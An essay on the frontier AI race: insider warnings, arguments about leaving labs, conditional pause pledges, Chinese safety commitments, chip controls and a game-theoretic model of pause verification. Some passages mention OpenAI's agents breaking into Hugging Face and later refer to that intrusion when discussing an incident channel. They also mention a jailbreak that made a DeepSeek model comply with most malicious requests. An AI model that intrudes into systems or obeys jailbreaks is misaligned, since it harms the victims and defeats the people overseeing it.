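People inside the companies can supply evidence that outside critics lack, and a legislator can dismiss a warning from an activist more easily than one from the people responsible for the work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend.) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

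Coxon's case shows that leaving can also be effective. His post drew more than 115 million views, and he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But people listened largely because he had worked on these models. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his testimony is more about where the race is heading than about misconduct.

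Company heads have also made it harder to claim that no slowdown is needed. By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, all within five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Two months later, the three and Musk backed a slower pace. Zuckerberg still argued that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act alone, and Huang said existing liability law should come first, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang now have to explain why the people running the leading projects disagree with them.

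Those people could also slow down without anyone's permission. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, on the employees' July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." Despite their credibility, they have not yet persuaded the president. He answered the September appeal with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

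### Whether it would be built anyway

People usually defend joining the race by arguing that others would build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among those building it. Scher and colleagues write that Musk has given roughly this reason for joining.

A company with close rivals is mostly right to claim that its own departure from the race would change little. Suppose three members of an agreement are level at the frontier, and an outsider would need twelve months to catch up if all three stopped. If one member stops, the other two carry on and progress at the frontier hardly slows. If all three stop, the frontier doesn't advance for a year, so the claim isn't true of the three as a group. Developers that can agree on audits have already shown that they can act together, so joining an agreement weakens this defence of racing, at least when the rivals it cites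 are fellow members.

Citing outsiders as a reason to continue is most defensible when they are close behind and can progress alone. It is least defensible when they depend on what members publish and sell, because their ability to build the technology then comes partly from members' continued work. Anthropic has accused actors linked to Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the copying helped. If it helped a lot, a developer that cites such rivals as its reason to continue is helping to create the threat they pose.

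Scher and colleagues accept much of the defence, writing that if only cautious developers stop, the rest will carry on, and that an American pause alone might gain around six months. They conclude that a halt must be global, not that it is pointless. Coxon is also hopeful about coordination and thinks the attack on Hugging Face made pacing agreements between American laboratories more feasible. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. Few people have their skills, so if enough of them refused, it might not happen.

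Even if the technology would arrive regardless, the argument for staying at an AI company holds only if careful people make the technology safer by staying. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, believes they do. He supports working for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that survival would then depend heavily on having people inside the companies who take alignment seriously. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. ("SURA" is Alexander's label for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness.) Mowshowitz agrees that preparing for the failure of a pause is sensible, but he thinks resignations help to bring a pause about. He also flatly rejects the idea that doing something evil is fine because somebody else would otherwise do it.

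Whether careful researchers should stay or leave depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance and would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent. Without a pause, the risk is 25 per cent if they stay and 30 per cent if they leave. Staying gives an overall risk of 23 per cent, and leaving does better only if it raises the chance of a pause above 28 per cent. Now suppose that alignment is much harder, so the risk without a pause is 90 per cent if they stay and 91 per cent if they leave. Leaving then does better if it raises the chance of a pause above about 11 per cent.

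Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent, and he thinks a really good effort without a global pause would have a more than 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. People who disagree this much about alignment will disagree about joining even if they agree on everything else.

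### Stopping if everyone else stops

A developer can take part in the race while saying that it would prefer nobody to run it and promising to stop if all the relevant parties did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Alexander announced a protest outside AI companies' offices on 21 March 2026 to ask for this promise. The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

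Critics want the promise in public because rivals and governments cannot act on a preference they don't know about. *Request to AGI organizations*, an earlier appeal, suggested that a laboratory could make coordination more likely by naming the conditions under which it would support a pause. Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that the debate has mostly been stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. A public statement would also weaken the first step of the legitimacy argument, since a company that says it would rather stop is not presenting its work as acceptable.

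Leaders have gone different distances towards it:

- Hassabis has come closest. At Davos in January 2026 he said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*. By March he had informally agreed in principle to something like a mutual pause, Alexander wrote, so the protesters left Google DeepMind alone. He has also proposed a standards body that would see models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.
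- Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Its conditional pledge to use that option is worded as an expectation, which is not quite a promise.
- Amodei said at Davos that a slower pace "would be better for the world". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.
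- Altman supports pacing but, as he said in September, not stopping.
- The 2023 letter that Musk signed asked every laboratory to halt, for at least six months.

Amodei's position is the least clear. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first would no longer apply if everyone stopped. Alexander has asked him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz, who passes on the request, presumes that Amodei's answer is no and wants him to say so. If he did, people would at least know that Anthropic is not building AI reluctantly.

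Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a pledge conditional on every rival "never has to be kept", because one of them will always refuse. That is a fair criticism if the pledge counts every laboratory in the world. A company could instead name the developers close enough to matter and promise to stop if they all agreed to, for as long as no other developer was within, say, six months of catching up. Rivals could then see whose agreement was missing.

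### Recruitment, investment and opinion

If joining lends legitimacy to the race, the whole field should grow after an agreement, including the developers that stay out. Leakage, by contrast, only moves business and staff from members to outsiders. Researchers could test for this growth by asking new staff at every frontier developer where they would otherwise have worked. Someone who gave up a career in medicine adds to the number of people in the race, but someone who turned down a rival developer, as many of Anthropic's recruits did, does not.

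Investment is harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning its decision to delay a training run made headlines, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A safety announcement on an ordinary trading day would be a better test, particularly if the shares of other AI companies moved too. Even then, a rise across the industry could mean that investors expected less competition, not that they had come to see the work as respectable.

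Opinion surveys would need to ask whether companies should build superhuman AI at all, which the June 2026 polls on who should set the rules did not. A simple comparison of polls before and after the autumn would not isolate the Accord's effect, because Coxon's post reached its huge audience only days before Amodei's essay and three weeks before the Accord. Adding the question to an experiment on whether the Accord reassures people would be more informative. If the critics are right, participants who read about the Accord should be more willing to let companies build superhuman AI. But they might be less willing, because they would have just learned that the companies themselves think such controls are necessary.

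## Western commitments when Chinese developers stay outside

People who argue that somebody else would build superhuman AI anyway usually have China in mind. The White House Accord and Amodei's second step leave out Chinese developers. However, a few Chinese developers have joined an international agreement, and many more have made safety promises in China.

### What Chinese developers have promised

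Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have joined the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese member had fulfilled the commitments by the summer of 2025, and that compliance was patchy everywhere at the time.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, coordinated by the country's AI Industry Alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found them very similar to the promises developers were making elsewhere. Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and gave slightly more weight to frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not take part that time, so its position is unclear. Another analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested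 that the government backed the association mainly to gain a role in international discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth through AI.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published the closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework. The laboratory released results from its own tests for frontier risks alongside it. Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

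DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the strongest Chinese developers, have not joined the Seoul commitments. METR's December 2025 list of published safety frameworks includes no Chinese companies, so apparently none of the three had by then said how dangerous a model would have to be for them to hold it back.

Chinese law binds these companies, but mostly on other matters. According to the talk *AI Policy in China*, developers have to register their models with the government and assess their safety themselves. Regulators could ask them to assess frontier dangers too, such as help with biological weapons. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law gave AI developers no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The standards body TC260 issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 (listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in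 China*), but the framework is only guidance. China could therefore turn its filing system into a check on dangerous models fairly quickly, but has not yet done so.

Chinese testers also know more than they publish. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of its reported results do not name the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so outsiders cannot tell which developer has a problem.

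Some developers outside China also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

### The argument that restraint only helps China

Critics of Western restraint argue that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, a Chinese developer will overtake them. They say dangerous systems would still be built, but by companies with weaker safeguards, and an authoritarian government could use them for surveillance, hacking and war.

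Anthropic favours pacing but shares much of this fear. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, said that the Chinese army was already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The paper also argued that a close race makes companies on both sides more likely to skip safety tests and governments more reluctant to require them.

The argument applies almost entirely to limits on how fast companies develop AI, because audits and better containment barely slow them down. Even then, it holds only if Chinese developers are close behind, can advance without Western chips and models, and would keep going while others slowed. Being first must also matter enough to justify the danger of hurrying.

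Chinese developers are close behind the leading ones. Epoch AI and the American government's testers put the gap at seven or eight months. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that Chinese models anyone can download had, in some cases, come within a year of the leading closed models.

Nobody knows whether Chinese developers would keep going if Western developers slowed down, because no Western slowdown has lasted long enough to find out. The Chinese government's emphasis on growth suggests that they would. But China's standards and internet regulators have warned that AI could go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Officials who believe this have their own reason to slow down, though the warning has not yet led to any limit on the pace of development.

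### Chips and copied models

Chinese developers depend on American technology in two ways, and both matter for how long a Western slowdown could last.

Chinese developers need chips. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese companies make up part of the difference through smuggling and data centres abroad. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. This was possible because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote use, but the Senate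 had not passed it by May.

The Commerce Department itself tightened the rules on 16 November, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may legally buy, while they tried to build their own. That could mean the controls matter less to them than Anthropic believes, or that they are accepting slower progress now to escape the controls later. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the shortage of computing power is real but that Chinese developers are adapting to it.

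Anthropic also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That may be too small a lead for a long pause. In Gan's follower model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a programme with an eleventh of the leader's chips would do its own research at about 30 per cent of the leader's speed. His main scenario assumes only 13 per cent. In a variant with 27 per cent and the same six-month lag, the leader could stop for about nine months before the follower caught up, instead of the main scenario's twelve. The comparison is rough because it treats each country as a single developer.

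Chinese developers also copy American models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers, then train their own models on them. It quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the industry's "back door", and a former ByteDance researcher who said laboratories use it to avoid building their own training data. An admission from inside the Chinese industry is better evidence than Anthropic's accusations, though it doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from copying.

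Western restraint also slows rivals that rely on distillation, even though distillation is often given as a reason why such restraint must fail. Its effect depends on what the members restrain. If they stop training but keep selling their existing models, rivals can go on copying those models until there is little left to gain from them. If they delay a release, rivals cannot copy the new model until it comes out.

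### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run a model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market.

This gets round Western safeguards even if no Chinese developer ever reaches the frontier, because misuse requires only a model that is capable enough. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That model dates from 2025, but an independent assessment in April 2026 found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety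 test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers.

Defenders can do a lot before a comparable Chinese model is available to download. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security faults in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who later downloads an equally capable model will not find those faults in an updated browser, but biological defences are slower to build.

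According to Anthropic, some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models to themselves, so there may be fewer leading Chinese models to download. Anyone can also download models from the French developer Mistral.

### The risk when two countries race

Gan's model also estimates the chance of catastrophe when two countries run dangerous programmes at once. He uses the same eighteen-month climb, in which the leader's programme has a 75 per cent chance of causing catastrophe at full speed. The follower again starts six months behind and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. It slows down only under an agreement. The model assumes that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other one.

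On these assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, and to 27 per cent if both do. Chinese cooperation lowers the risk by only two percentage points in this case, probably because the pause comes early, when even a follower that catches up has a fairly weak model. Cooperation helps more by allowing a longer pause. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than twelve months, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 per cent.

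The table gives Gan's results when only the leader restrains itself. The middle columns show where the first catastrophe starts. Rounding affects some totals.

| What the leading country does | Global chance of catastrophe | From the leader | From the follower | Global chance if finishing first does not end the other's danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
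| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and raises safety research to 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Keeps racing but raises safety research to 25% | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Lets researchers use only models that are some months old | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Slows down enough to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

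The last two rows are the best evidence for critics of Western restraint. If the follower did not exist, the risk ceiling would cut the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models would cut it to 68. With the follower racing, both rules make the world more dangerous than an unrestrained race would. They slow the leader mostly late in development, when models are most capable, which gives the follower time to nearly catch up with an equally dangerous system and less safety knowledge.

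Others have proposed similar rules. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly risk ceiling, and Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which is much like Gan's restriction to older models. Amodei's waits may be shorter than the one Gan tested, so Gan's result doesn't show that they would raise global risk. It does suggest that American legislators should check how such a rule performs against a foreign competitor before they pass it.

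The most severe limits can fail too. Gan's common rule for the three laboratories in his racing model leaves 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research. If all three are American and follow the rule, a racing Chinese follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. The best constant limit that keeps the American lead allows 2.5 per cent, and it leaves a global risk of 57 per cent unless the laboratories also do more safety research.

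All of this depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Gan says he assumes this and does not derive it. In practice, the winner might have to disable a nuclear power's AI programme or persuade its government to give it up. If the follower instead carries on until it completes its own climb, the chance of catastrophe under the 24-month mutual pause rises from 7 to 79 per cent. Under the leader's own twelve-month pause, it is 94 per cent.

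Dropping the assumption that winning stops the other country's programme also removes nearly all the harm from the two bad rules. The chance of catastrophe is then 99 per cent under a risk ceiling, the same as under racing, and 97 per cent under the restriction to older models. So in this model, domestic restraint seriously increases the risk only if winning stops the other country's programme. But racing is not the best policy in either case. If winning does stop the programme, the leader can pause for a year, still finish first and cut the risk from 80 to 29 per cent. If it doesn't, hurrying to finish first leaves the danger from the other country in place.

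Safety knowledge that crosses the border greatly reduces the risk when both countries finish their climbs. With a twelve-month pause by the leader, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower does as much safety research as a leader does at full speed. It falls to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its lower rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In an unrestrained race, either change lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. Western developers that slow down therefore have good reason to publish safety methods where Chinese engineers can use them, provided the methods do not also speed up capability research.

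None of these figures is a forecast. If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, racing leads to catastrophe 87 per cent of the time. The leader's best pause lowers that to 49 per cent, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 26 per cent. These figures again assume that finishing first ends the danger.

### Keeping a mutual pause

A mutual pause lasts only if neither government expects to gain by restarting in secret. Gan tests this with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that restarts in secret gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if the other finds out and restarts too. Restarting in secret stops being worthwhile once the chance that the other country responds in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

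How much inspection this takes depends on how long a cheat would need to gain its advantage. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m cases a month and there are w months in which to respond, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

This reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to overtake, so inspectors need a rate of 0.032 a month. But both countries keep installing chips, so after two years of full compliance a secret programme could overtake in 5.7 months, and inspectors would need about twice the original rate.

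Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Gan assumes a cost of 27 per unit of the inspection rate m, so they will pay for a rate of at most 0.056. That is too slow once the response time drops below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost keeps the pause workable until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any pause from beginning. If the treaty also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and the pause can last until month 25.5.

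Gan admits that some of these payoffs are not based on evidence, so the dates mean little. The mechanism is more credible. A pause can become harder to police even though neither side has cheated and the gap between them has not changed. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is weak protection, because a government that cheated would go undetected about two times in three.

### Widening the lead or bringing China in

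Besides coordination among democracies, Anthropic wants stricter export controls and action against distillation. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington acts soon, which matches the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. But if American companies use the lead to develop AI more slowly, less of it will remain as a military advantage or as leverage over Beijing.

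Gan's results support adding controls to restraint. If chip controls halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, and the leader used the extra time to pause longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 24 per cent. Halving diffusion would lower it to 18 per cent, so better security at American laboratories may be worth more than another round of chip controls. Gan leaves out the cost of both policies and assumes that finishing first ends the danger.

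Anthropic also claims that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. Gan's model only partly supports this. A follower with fewer chips needs longer to overtake the leader, which makes a pause easier to police. But a follower that expects to lose a race badly also gains less from an agreement that preserves its position, so it is more tempted to cheat. In the model, the pause becomes unworkable after 18.9 months if the leader would win half of the control at stake in a race, but after only 2.9 months if it would win 60 per cent. So a large American lead could make China more likely to break an agreement, even if it also makes China more willing to talk.

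The Trump administration wants to keep the US lead in AI without pacing development. Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

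Chinese state media see little difference between the two American positions. Tom's Hardware quotes a *China Daily* commentary that described the support for Amodei's September essay as a coordinated attempt to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," the newspaper wrote. *China Daily* speaks for a government that wants the chip controls lifted, so it would probably have objected to any plan that kept them. Still, its suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic argues openly in its own paper for a lasting lead over China. The company's offer to slow down together is hard to believe while it is also lobbying to cut off China's chips.

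Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder China and the United States each seek security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models.

Some Western critics would bring China in from the start. The Toda Peace Institute argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, including those their governments don't trust, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Its model is nuclear safeguards, which cover rivals as well as allies. It also concedes that negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A process open to every country could easily take longer than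 the American lead lasts. The two countries with frontier developers could move faster by themselves, but other countries that face the same dangers would have no say.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments had talked about AI before, with little result. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The present dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had supported putting AI on the summit's agenda because Chinese models would soon be as dangerous as American ones and a model built in either country could cause harm anywhere.

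The September summit in Washington added a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Both governments describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and promise another exchange no later than November.

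If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick warning through the channel could stop Beijing from retaliating. But in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

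Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting referred to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. It is unclear whether the exchange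 expected for November went beyond the leaders' own conversation.

The dispute over chips continued throughout. The new American restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had advised both governments to keep export controls and open-weight models out of the talks and let technical experts compare safety practices. That would protect the dialogue from the trade dispute but leave out two of the main reasons Chinese developers matter to Western agreements.

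A joint pause would need far more than the two governments have announced. Inspectors would have to count chips, audit data centres and check training runs in both countries. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
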